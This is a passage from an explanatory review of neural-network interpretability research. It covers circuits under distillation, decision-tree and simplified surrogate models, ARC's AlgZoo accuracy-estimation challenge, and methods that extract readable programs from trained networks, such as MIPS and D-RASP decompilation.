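Haskins and Adams report that DistilGPT-2's circuit is much smaller than GPT-2's, but they didn't test whether people understand it better. Their evidence on individual heads is mixed. They looked at the five tokens most strongly promoted by the head that helps work out the next number. In GPT-2, these included the correct number in 87% of examples, but also the last number in the text in 59%. In DistilGPT-2, the figures were 97% and 4%, so its head has a much clearer role. In DistilBERT, however, a head that detects numbers also seems to record which words are near each other, while the matching head in BERT is more specialised. Ablating this number-detecting head reduced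 performance by 7% in BERT and 100% in DistilBERT.

### Some circuits survive and others do not

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) also compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2 in *What Survives Distillation?*. They used the "Mary and John" sentences and sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with two digits higher than 32.

DistilGPT-2 was nearly as accurate as GPT-2 on the years (87.3% compared with 94.0%). On the names, GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. DistilGPT-2 may tend to pick whichever name appears twice, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this. GPT-2 has heads that find the right name and copy it to the end, but none of DistilGPT-2's heads do this. Studying only DistilGPT-2 would therefore not show how GPT-2 solves this task.

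For the years, a head in layer 4 of the student has almost the same attention pattern as one in layer 9 of the teacher (correlation 0.945). Haskins and Adams matched the same two heads for working out the next number. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the teacher's mechanism moving to an earlier layer in the student.

A simpler explanation may be that distillation preserved these heads instead of recreating them. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of about half of GPT-2's layers. The two heads are both head 1 in their layers, and the heads in each of the other two pairs that Haskins and Adams matched in the number task also share a number. This would be a strange coincidence unless the student had inherited the heads. A student with random starting weights might have much less in common with its teacher.

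Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's six layers. This is plausible, but they studied only two circuits in one student, which is too few to establish it, and they did not trace the student's whole circuit for the years.

Distillation can also simplify how a model's answers depend on its input. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, measured interactions between words. For example, "green hand" can mean "beginner", which neither word means alone. To measure the interaction, they hide words and see how the model's score for the right answer changes:

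interaction = score with both words − score with only "green" − score with only "hand" + score with neither

If these scores were 5, 1, 1 and 0, the interaction would be 3. Wang and colleagues calculated interactions for every combination of words in an instruction, using students from three model families and six distillation methods. After distillation, the students relied on fewer strong interactions than before. Ordinary training on the same data did not reduce the number as much.

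However, most of the students' remaining interactions were not the teacher's. Before distillation, 20–22% of the teacher's strongest tenth of interactions were also in the student's strongest tenth. After distillation, 21–32% were, compared with the 10% expected by chance. These students are simpler in that fewer combinations of words affect their answers, but we can't tell from this whether their weights or circuits are easier to read.

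### Training a student to copy a circuit

If matching outputs doesn't transfer the mechanism, training could target it directly. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. They chose two tasks whose circuits researchers had already studied. The tasks were remembering which object is in which box and working out what a character in a story believes, even if the belief is false.

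The training minimises

error on the teacher's answers + 0.5 × sum over matched pairs of heads of (1 − similarity)

The similarity measure compares how the teacher's head and the student's head group the inputs. It doesn't compare their activations number by number, because the models have different sizes and their axes are arbitrary. If the teacher's head has similar activations for prompts A and B but different ones for prompt C, the student's head should show the same pattern. A similarity of 1 means that the patterns are the same.

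To decide which heads to pair, Wadhwa and colleagues ablated each relevant head and measured how far accuracy fell below the student's normal accuracy. They used this baseline for the teacher's heads too, so in effect they paired heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, even though the heads may have quite different functions. Suppose the student normally scores 72% and the teacher 85%. A student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points would be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 15, because both models end up at 70%.

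Despite this weakness, the pairing helped. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter student:

| Training | Objects in boxes | Characters' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 62% |
| The same, plus randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus matching whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| The same, plus heads paired by ablation | 82% | 65% |

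The teacher scored 85% and 76%. The advantage over matching whole layers was reliable for the boxes but not for this student's results on beliefs.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the student acquired the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues looked inside the smaller student on the box task. The similarity of paired heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, but this is weak evidence because the training rewarded it directly. Two other results are more informative. Three heads that should attend to the correct object gave it 56% of their attention, compared with 37% before training and 44% after training on answers alone. The correlation between how much the student's heads and their partners in the teacher mattered for the answer also rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. At least part of the mechanism seems to have transferred, but with a correlation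 of 0.55, the two networks' mechanisms may still differ considerably.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that their method could lead to more interpretable students, but they did not test this. The method doesn't make the student any smaller or sparser than ordinary distillation would. But it might help someone who already understands the teacher's circuit to interpret the student, because they would know which of the student's heads to examine and what to expect from them.

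### Decision trees as stand-ins

A student can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the patient's temperature above 38°C?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A person can follow a small tree by hand.

To fit a tree to a network, we run the network on many inputs and record its answers. We then choose the question that best separates inputs with different answers, and repeat this within each group until nearly all the inputs in a group have the same answer or the tree reaches a size limit. We fit the tree to the network's answers even when they are wrong.

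In *Beyond Sparsity* (2018), Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks that small decision trees can imitate. They added a penalty equal to the average number of questions a tree needs to reproduce the network's predictions. Training requires an estimate of how a small change to each weight would affect the penalty. Tree-fitting can't provide this, so they trained a second network to estimate it, which roughly doubled the training time. The resulting networks were more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the same tasks, and the trees imitating them matched the networks' predictions on about 85–90% of test examples.

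In the other 10–15% of cases, the tree gives a different answer from the network, so its questions can't explain what the network did. Among 10,000 patients, that would be 1,000 to 1,500. If the network has a rare but dangerous fault, all the patients it affects could be among them.

A high rate of agreement can also be uninformative if one answer is much more common than the rest, so Zhang used Cohen's kappa to correct for this. Allowing more questions can improve agreement, but a full tree with 20 levels of questions has more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to read. A tree that is small and accurate enough could replace the network, and researchers have used trees this way to make systems easier to verify.

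### Stand-ins that fail on new inputs

A simplified model that agrees with the original on one set of inputs may not agree with it on another. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tests this with small transformers trained on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the right closing bracket.

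Each model has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers tried three ways of simplifying the second layer's head. One kept only the main directions in its queries and keys, another replaced each query and key with the nearest of a few typical examples, and the third gave all the attention to the single best match.

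With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions did worse at depths 11 and 12, where the original was often right.

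To see how this can happen, suppose a model represents depth with two numbers. The first is +10 at odd depths and −10 at even depths, and the second is the depth itself, from 1 to 10. The first number varies much more, so a method that keeps only the direction of greatest variation will keep it and lose most of the second. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even may be enough for simple strings, but it can't distinguish brackets at depths 3, 5 and 7 when all are still open. The researchers similarly found that simplified versions of the real models captured the difference between odd and even depths but missed finer details.

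By contrast, the version that gave all the attention to the best match was faithful on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. Someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original network handles deeper nesting.

The researchers also trained four-layer models on Java code and simplified one head at a time. The largest gap involved a head that helps repeat names from earlier in the code. When the original model predicted a name correctly, the simplified version made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in other programming languages. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger errors than simplifying a single head.

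Fitting the simplified version to more varied data might help, but no dataset includes every input the network will receive. Also, a feature that is faint in the data can still be essential on unusual inputs. Drori found the same problem in 2026 tests of pruned circuits.

### A stricter test of understanding

A network that is already tiny can be studied directly, without a simplified copy, so in principle someone could study all of it. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks for testing how far this is possible. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

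By ARC's demanding standard, a good explanation must let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate and compares it with sampling, where the network is run on random inputs and the correct answers are counted. For a network with 95.3% accuracy, sampling 10,000 inputs typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate must be at least as accurate with the same amount of computing power.

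The comparison matters most for rare events. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million inputs. All three then hold once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so sampling would almost never find a failure. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of this kind in which about 3 million samples are needed instead of 10¹⁸. These estimates are not proofs, and whether they could be used instead of proofs is a separate question.

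### Understanding ten parameters

One of the smallest networks in the collection has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one, so the network has to say which number is smaller. Its two neurons, p and q, are updated after each number. ARC's analysis led to a perfect version with very simple weights:

1. After reading x: p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x).
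2. After reading y: new p = ReLU(y − p + q) and new q = ReLU(p − q − y).
3. The score for "x is smaller" is new p − new q, and the score for "y is smaller" is the reverse.

After the first step, p − q always equals x. The second step therefore gives ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y), and the score for "x is smaller" is y − x. For x = 3 and y = 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly classifies x as smaller.

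Training produced less tidy weights, and they work only because they balance. As an invented example, suppose the second step used y − 0.8p for the first neuron and 1.2p − y for the second. If x is positive and y is close to it, both neurons are on and the score is

(y − 0.8x) − (1.2x − y) = 2y − 2x

This still gives the right answer, because the errors in 0.8 and 1.2 cancel. If 1.2 were 1.3, the score would be 2y − 2.1x, and the network would be wrong whenever y was between x and 1.05x. A reader therefore can't tell whether either weight is correct without looking at the other.

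ARC found that the real network behaves as a different linear function in each of six input regions. In four of them, simple checks of the weights prove that the network answers correctly. The other two surround the line where x equals y, and the multipliers of x and y need to be equal there. They match only to about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer is very slightly tilted.

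The random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from zero. The error rate is therefore the share of a full circle between the true line and the tilted one, which is 1 ÷ (2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs.

ARC's second test of whether an explanation is complete is called surprise accounting. It measures how much coincidence the explanation has to assume, in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, and checking four of the regions adds 4 more. The near-perfect balance in each of the other two regions adds 11 bits, equivalent to a 1-in-2,048 coincidence, which brings the total to 40. An explanation counts as complete if its total is no more than the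 amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and ARC considers 40 bits plausible for this network.

Checking every region would not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling.

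### The network with 432 parameters

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers worked out what a few of its neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest input, and another stores how much the latest input raised that maximum. After the list 3, 1, 5, for example, they hold about 3 and 2. Other neurons use these values to find the maximum without one particular recent number. This is useful because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest.

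ARC used this idea to design by hand a network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The researchers described five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. These descriptions are approximate, and their errors build up. ARC could not turn this partial understanding into a competitive estimate of accuracy, and posed the problem as a public challenge.

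Two readers posted attempts in the discussion of ARC's article. The first found a formula for the activity of four neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99% of the variation in their activity, or about 95% for some subsets. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this behaviour and had not examined much of the rest of the network.

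The second reader, Martin Keane, found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every input except the largest two is set to zero, so its mistakes must come from interference by the smaller numbers. Keane also found that the network behaves differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Keane then began tracking which neurons are on at each step, because the calculation is linear once this is known. When another commenter asked for a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, Keane reported getting close. Neither reader posted a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling, so neither met ARC's test.

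The test does not measure readability in the ordinary sense. A computer could pass it by checking millions of regions without helping anyone understand how the network works, and ARC acknowledges that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Conversely, ARC's researchers understood enough about the 432-parameter network to design a better one, but still failed the test. Their partial explanation may be good enough for someone who wants a general idea of the algorithm, but it isn't enough for someone who needs to know how often the network will fail.

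### Why each part of a small network may have several jobs

When a network has few parameters for its task, training can pack several pieces of information together, much like storing the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 37. This saves space, but reading either digit requires knowing how they were combined, and changing the number may affect both. The clearest sign of such packing in ARC's collection is the difference in size between a hand-built network and a trained one. The hand-built design uses 22 neurons with recognisable roles, while the trained network has only 16. The trained network is too small for that design, so it must either share neurons between roles or use another method.

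Isolating a circuit is also harder when functions share components. Keane found that ablating almost any of the 16 neurons badly reduced accuracy, so we learn little from this about what each neuron contributes. The DistilBERT head that appears to perform two functions may be a milder case of sharing, and superposition may be another.

The number of neurons and the number of connections therefore affect readability differently, as Gao and colleagues found when they widened their sparse models. DistilGPT-2 and DistilBERT have fewer layers than their teachers, but those layers are still dense. A student designed to be readable might instead have at least as many neurons as its teacher, but only a few connections per neuron. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues linked to a dense one with bridges come closest to this design.

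## Can a readable program be recovered from a trained network?

A program has to be more complete than a circuit or a description in words, because a computer must be able to run it. ARC's researchers could say what five of the 16 neurons in their network do, but a program with most of its steps missing wouldn't produce any answers. But once a program is complete, people can test, edit and check it like any other software, without the network.

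### How a program differs from a circuit

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but someone still has to work out what each part does. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that most methods search for a new circuit for every combination of model and task. Many circuits are also tied to a sentence template. For example, a circuit that includes a connection from the second word to the last doesn't directly apply to a sentence where the important word comes tenth.

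One instruction in a program can apply to every position in a text. "Find the earlier copy of this token and output the token after it" is a single instruction whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand. A circuit for the same behaviour would need a connection from every position where the earlier copy might be, so a longer text would need more connections.

Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, converts programs written in RASP into transformer weights. Recovering a program from a trained network is harder because nothing in training requires the weights to be arranged as a list of instructions.

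### Reading a formula from redundant neurons

In a very simple case, the formula is almost visible in the weights. Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification*, trained a network with eight hidden neurons to recognise pairs of whole numbers that satisfy two conditions:

4x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 9 < 0

One neuron had input weights of 4.04 and 6.06 and a constant of 18.18. Dividing all three by 2.02 gives 2, 3 and 9, the numbers in the second condition. Three other neurons had nearly the same ratios, and the remaining four matched the first condition. The network had learned four rescaled copies of each condition, which were easy to recognise by comparing ratios instead of sizes.

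Kobayashi and colleagues extracted only the individual conditions from the network. The later weights were harder to read, so they applied a standard logic method to the training examples to decide whether to join the conditions with "and" or "or". The finished formula therefore describes the data, and only part of it comes from the network.

### Simplify first, then write the code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated the whole process with a method called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and store what they need to remember in a row of numbers called the hidden state:

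new state = f(old state, next input)
output = g(new state)

MIPS has four steps:

1. *Find a small network.* The search tries networks of different shapes and looks for the simplest one that gets every test example right.
2. *Normalise it.* A series of transformations rewrites the weights in a simpler form without changing the outputs, apart from a final rounding step.
3. *Convert the hidden state* into whole numbers or bits.
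4. *Fit formulas* to the functions f and g, and insert them into a Python template.

The second step deals with the kind of freedom described earlier for ReLU networks. Suppose a network has to store its last two inputs, 5 and 3. It could store them directly or store their sum and difference, 8 and 2, because later weights can recover the inputs from those. When f is linear, infinitely many such mixtures work, and training usually produces an untidy one. MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state so that its numbers interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

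The effect is clear in a network that adds up the last five inputs. Without normalisation, the program starts its five variables at values like 198 and 483 and updates them with instructions like "next a = −b + c + 190". With normalisation, the variables hold the last five inputs, each passes its value to the next, and the output is their sum. Both programs have the same number of lines, so comparing their lengths would not show the improvement.

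In the third step, the hidden state might be a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so we can write each value as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program then only needs to track k. Michaud and colleagues generalised this to states with several numbers, where the values form a slanted grid.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states instead formed four tight clusters, which is enough to represent two bits. MIPS turned them into the method people use on paper:

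- The next digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input bits and the carry are 1.
- The next carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

The researchers then used Dafny, a language for proving properties of programs, to show that this program adds any binary numbers correctly. The proof does not cover the network itself.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 when it had to write a program from example lists, with three attempts per task. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The MIPS result is still notable because the method produced correct programs without a person reading the networks and without learning from code that people had written.

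The 62 tasks include only those that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so every failure occurred during extraction. Some networks stored information in continuous values, for example when finding the most common number in a list. In others, the states almost formed a grid, but a few were assigned the wrong whole number, so no simple formula fitted every case. Michaud and colleagues note that a person could often still see the right formula.

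### Writing out a transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues translate the entire network into a program and then simplify the program, rather than simplifying the network first. The networks are ordinary small transformers in the style of GPT-2.

Their language, Decompiled RASP or D-RASP, starts with two variables. One records which token is at each position, and the other records the position's number. Four operations create everything else:

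- *Select* scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one.
- *Aggregate* uses these scores to average a variable over the positions.
- *Element-wise operations* transform the variables at a single position, as an MLP layer does.
- *Project* turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum of contributions. If these stay separate as they pass through the network, each can have its own variable with a meaning such as "how often each token has appeared so far", whereas a neuron's activation has no such label.

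LayerNorm prevents this separation because its standard deviation varies with the input, so Huang and colleagues replace

(x − average) ÷ standard deviation × gain + constant

with

(x − average) × new gain + constant

where the new gain is the same for every input. They proved that if this replacement doesn't change what the network computes, a D-RASP program exists that gives exactly the same outputs, and the proof shows how to write it. In practice the replacement is only approximate, so they measure how often the answers still match.

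An exact translation can be useless to a reader. Even a transformer with one layer and one attention head becomes a 13-line program. Four select lines compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens and positions with positions. Two more lines average the tokens or the positions, and the rest compute the MLP and the output scores.

The number of lines in the program grows extremely fast with the model's depth. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head can compare every variable with every other one, so the four heads in the fourth layer, which compare 2,000 variables, account for 16 million of the full program's 16,201,616 lines.

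### From 16 million lines to three

Each of Huang and colleagues' models does only one task, so they prune to shorten the whole program. Every part has an adjustable gate that can replace it with a learned constant. Training rewards matching the original model's probabilities and penalises each part kept. They first prune whole connections between heads and MLP layers, then prune finer parts only in what remains, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

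The next stage makes the remaining operations easier to read. Where possible, the method splits an MLP operation with several inputs into separate operations with one input each. It then tries to replace learned functions and matrices with named ones from a library, called primitives. For example, one primitive means "the key equals the query", and another keeps only the largest number in a list. The method keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the model. It simplifies most of the other matrices by making them sparse and rounding their entries to whole numbers.

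For finding the most frequent character in a string, the result has three lines:

1. a1 = the average of the token variable over all positions so far, with equal weights
2. scores = a1, with each token's share as its own score
3. prediction = softmax(scores), which turns the scores into probabilities

If we leave out the start and end markers, a1 for the string "b a b c" is 0.5 for b and 0.25 each for a and c, and b gets the highest score. The same three lines work for a string of any length and use no position numbers or MLP.

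The program extracted from a one-layer model had 56 lines, while the one extracted from a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Most of the larger program was unnecessary for the task.

### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

A second program copies a list in which no number appears twice. After "14 23 6 9" and a separator, the model has to write "14 23 6 9" again. The program first creates a variable, a1, that stores the previous token at each position:

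| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | start | 14 | 23 | 6 |

To continue after writing 23, the program finds the position where a1 is 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. A special rule for the separator produces the first number, and a constant favours stopping when no other token has a high score. If 23 appeared twice in the list, two positions would match and the program would have no way to choose between them. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here an automatic method produced it as code.

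The sorting program gives the most attention to the smallest number above the current one. When sorting 10, 15, 4 and 9, the attention after 9 falls mainly on 10 and less on 15. An MLP operation then keeps only the strongest candidate. None of these operations matched a primitive, but the researchers could read them from the patterns in the matrices.

The most interesting comparison is between two ways of counting brackets. Gao and colleagues' sparse model judged nesting by comparing an average with a fixed cut-off, so it failed on long lists. A D-RASP program for brackets nested up to four deep also uses averages, but it allows another opening bracket only if

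share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

Each string has one start marker. With two unclosed brackets, the left side of the rule is 0.2 and the right side is 0.4 in a string of ten tokens, and they are 0.02 and 0.04 in a string of a hundred. Both sides shrink at the same rate as the string grows, so the rule doesn't depend on length. The model allowed the right symbols at every position in 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens, although it had trained only on strings of up to 50.

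### Which models can be turned into programs?

Huang and colleagues trained all their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They count a model as generalising if it is at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs. They count decompilation as successful if the program gives the model's answer at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. A successful program may therefore differ from its model on up to a tenth of inputs, which limits what anyone can prove about the model from the program.

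They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. For a formal language, the model has to predict which symbols could come next at each position.

| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

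The table shows the best model for each task. The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s.

The method failed on five languages whose models generalised, and all five models needed LayerNorm in its original form. One of these languages has brackets nested up to three deep, and failure there is odd because the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Failure on another is less surprising because theory suggests that no short program for it exists in a closely related version of RASP. Its model may have passed the length test only because the test strings were too easy.

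Comparing several models trained on the same task separates generalisation from size:

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Accuracy up to 50 tokens | Accuracy at 101–150 tokens | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 1 | 4 | 256 | 100% | 98.4% | Yes |
| Most frequent character | 4 | 4 | 256 | 100% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Copying | 2 | 1 | 64 | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
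| Copying | 4 | 4 | 256 | 100% | 0% | No |
| Copying backwards | 2 | 1 | 64 | 100% | 99.2% | Yes |
| Copying backwards | 2 | 4 | 256 | 100% | 0% | No |
| Copying backwards | 4 | 1 | 256 | 100% | 99.6% | Yes |

In the forward copying task, the small model is the readable one. In the backward task, the largest model is readable, but a model with half as many layers is not. All seven models score perfectly on inputs of the lengths seen in training, so we can't tell from ordinary accuracy which ones can be turned into short programs.

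### A simple algorithm or a small network?

These results suggest that readability depends more on whether training found a simple algorithm than on how many weights the network has. This fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. Theory had shown that transformers could run such programs, but not that trained transformers do.

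Surplus weights still make a program harder to recover. The four-layer model for the most frequent character needed far more pruning than the one-layer model. But the algorithm could still be recovered, because the model's answers hardly depended on the extra parts.

The failures may have another explanation. A program had to match its model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that breaks down beyond 50 may give erratic answers that no short program can reproduce. Huang and colleagues tested this with six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor on longer inputs. When the programs had to match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six models could be decompiled. For the other three, making LayerNorm linear still reduced the match to almost zero, so wrong answers on long inputs were not the only problem. Six models are too few to show how common each case is.

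Keeping the original LayerNorm didn't help much either. Most of the models that failed still needed a large share of their connections to reproduce their own answers, so LayerNorm was not the only obstacle to a short program.

Further evidence comes from repeated training. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points:

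| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved bit strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

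Turning networks into programs can help with the problem of multiple circuits. In the first row, seven pruned networks with different connections all became the same three-line program, because a program doesn't record which head or layer carries out a step. In the sixth row, though, seven circuits still produced four different programs.

The link between generalisation and decompilation is strong, but the table contains exceptions. Three models generalised to longer lists without repeated pairs but couldn't be decompiled. Two models for the interleaved strings were decompiled although neither generalised. This is possible because a program only has to reproduce its model's answers, including the wrong ones.

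### How far does the result reach?

These are tiny models trained on artificial tasks. A language model has to learn grammar, facts and many different skills at once, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no short program is likely to describe everything it learns. They wanted to find out whether transformers ever learn short programs, which is easier to test in a controlled setting with one task per model. They suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular skills, and cite induction heads as a sign of this. Nobody has yet tested the method on a large language model.

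The models also represent positions in an older way than most current language models do, with a separate learned code for each position number. The researchers chose this design because the theory of generalisation to longer inputs is best developed for it. They note that many of their programs don't use position numbers at all, but the translation would still have to be extended to handle current designs.

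The requirement for a linear LayerNorm is a more serious restriction. The researchers say that a program that passes the match test reproduces the original model's behaviour, whatever was done to LayerNorm, and that the requirement usually holds for models that generalise. But it failed for five of the 14 languages on which models generalised, and the method can't determine whether those models run short algorithms that depend on LayerNorm or have no short algorithm at all.

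People chose the primitives in the library, which could make the programs look more familiar than the networks really are, but the primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. The average match accuracy was 95% both before and after the replacements, and a primitive that changed many answers would have been rejected.

Most operations in these programs are still tables of numbers or small learned functions. The three-line program for finding the most frequent character is as short as it looks, but the first line of the sorting program contains a matrix with over 22,000 entries, because the task uses 150 different numbers. We can read this matrix only because its entries follow a regular pattern.

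The most serious objection is that the experiments don't fully separate two explanations for decompilation's failures. Huang and colleagues interpret most failures as evidence that the model has no short program to extract, but they acknowledge that the method can also fail when one exists, for example if the MLP operations can't be split. Testing the method on InterpBench, a collection of transformers described by Tan and colleagues, would be a useful check. These transformers were trained to preserve the computation of a known program while having weights more like those of an ordinary model. If decompilation often failed on them, its failures on other models would be weaker evidence that those models have no short program.

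### Networks built to become programs

A network designed for extraction avoids the need to translate an arbitrary set of weights. But it has to solve the task within restrictions that ordinary networks don't have, and the program extracted from it explains only that network.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed transformers that convert directly into Python. The residual stream consists of separate named variables, and each component writes its result to a new variable instead of adding it to existing ones. In the basic type of attention head, a learned rule pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies a value from the closest matching position. During training, the network can mix several rules, but the mixtures gradually sharpen until one rule remains in each place. The resulting Python program behaves exactly like the trained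 network.

This makes the program faithful to the network, but doesn't guarantee that the program is correct or easy to understand. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks on nine tasks and measured the percentage of complete answers that were correct, as well as the percentage of individual tokens. For listing the values in a sequence from most to least frequent, the best program got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

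Sharpening the rules can also reduce accuracy. At one point during training on addition, the network with mixed rules answered 90.5% of problems correctly, while the program extracted from it answered 14.2% correctly.

In one case, the code made a hidden mistake easy to explain. A program that counts how often each value appears made no errors on its test set, but given seven copies of the number 4, it returned six. Lee and colleagues could see from the code that it had counted to seven correctly, but seven wasn't on its list of possible answers because no training example had required it. They added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were then correct on all 335,922 possible inputs with one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

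The frequency-ranking program shows how code can be readable line by line and still be hard to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. One instruction correctly counts four 4s. The program then multiplies this count by learned weights and adds the results to the scores for the second place:

| | Score for "3" | Score for "4" |
|---|---|---|
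| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| From the count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

Without the count, the program would have ranked the right answer higher. This explains one mistake, but Lee and colleagues failed to recover the program's general ranking method. Much of that method is in the weights that combine the results, and printing those weights in Python doesn't make them easier to interpret.

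Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have a learned function of a single number on each connection, and their neurons only add, whereas each neuron in an ordinary network applies a fixed function. A person can plot one of these learned functions and often recognise it as a familiar one, such as a square or a sine. The networks can also multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) ÷ 4 needs only sums and functions of one number. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new way to build neural networks could make AI more understandable*, the researchers behind the recent work had tested the networks' readability only on simple artificial data. The networks also take more time and computing power to train than ordinary ones.

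*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains the Discrete Transformer, the closest successor to MIPS, on many of the same tasks. Each variable in its residual stream is a single number. Attention heads can only fetch a number from another position, and small MLPs, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic. After training, one procedure tests whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "fetch the previous number", and another searches for a formula that fits each MLP.

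The extracted programs solved 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks in the comparison perfectly, while MIPS had solved 21. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, so the comparison doesn't test what the network can learn in general. The clearest advance is on five tasks that MIPS can't handle because they involve continuous values, such as the height of a falling object.

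Surplus parts make these programs longer too. One network had to say whether exactly one of the last two bits, a and b, is 1. The extracted program was equivalent to

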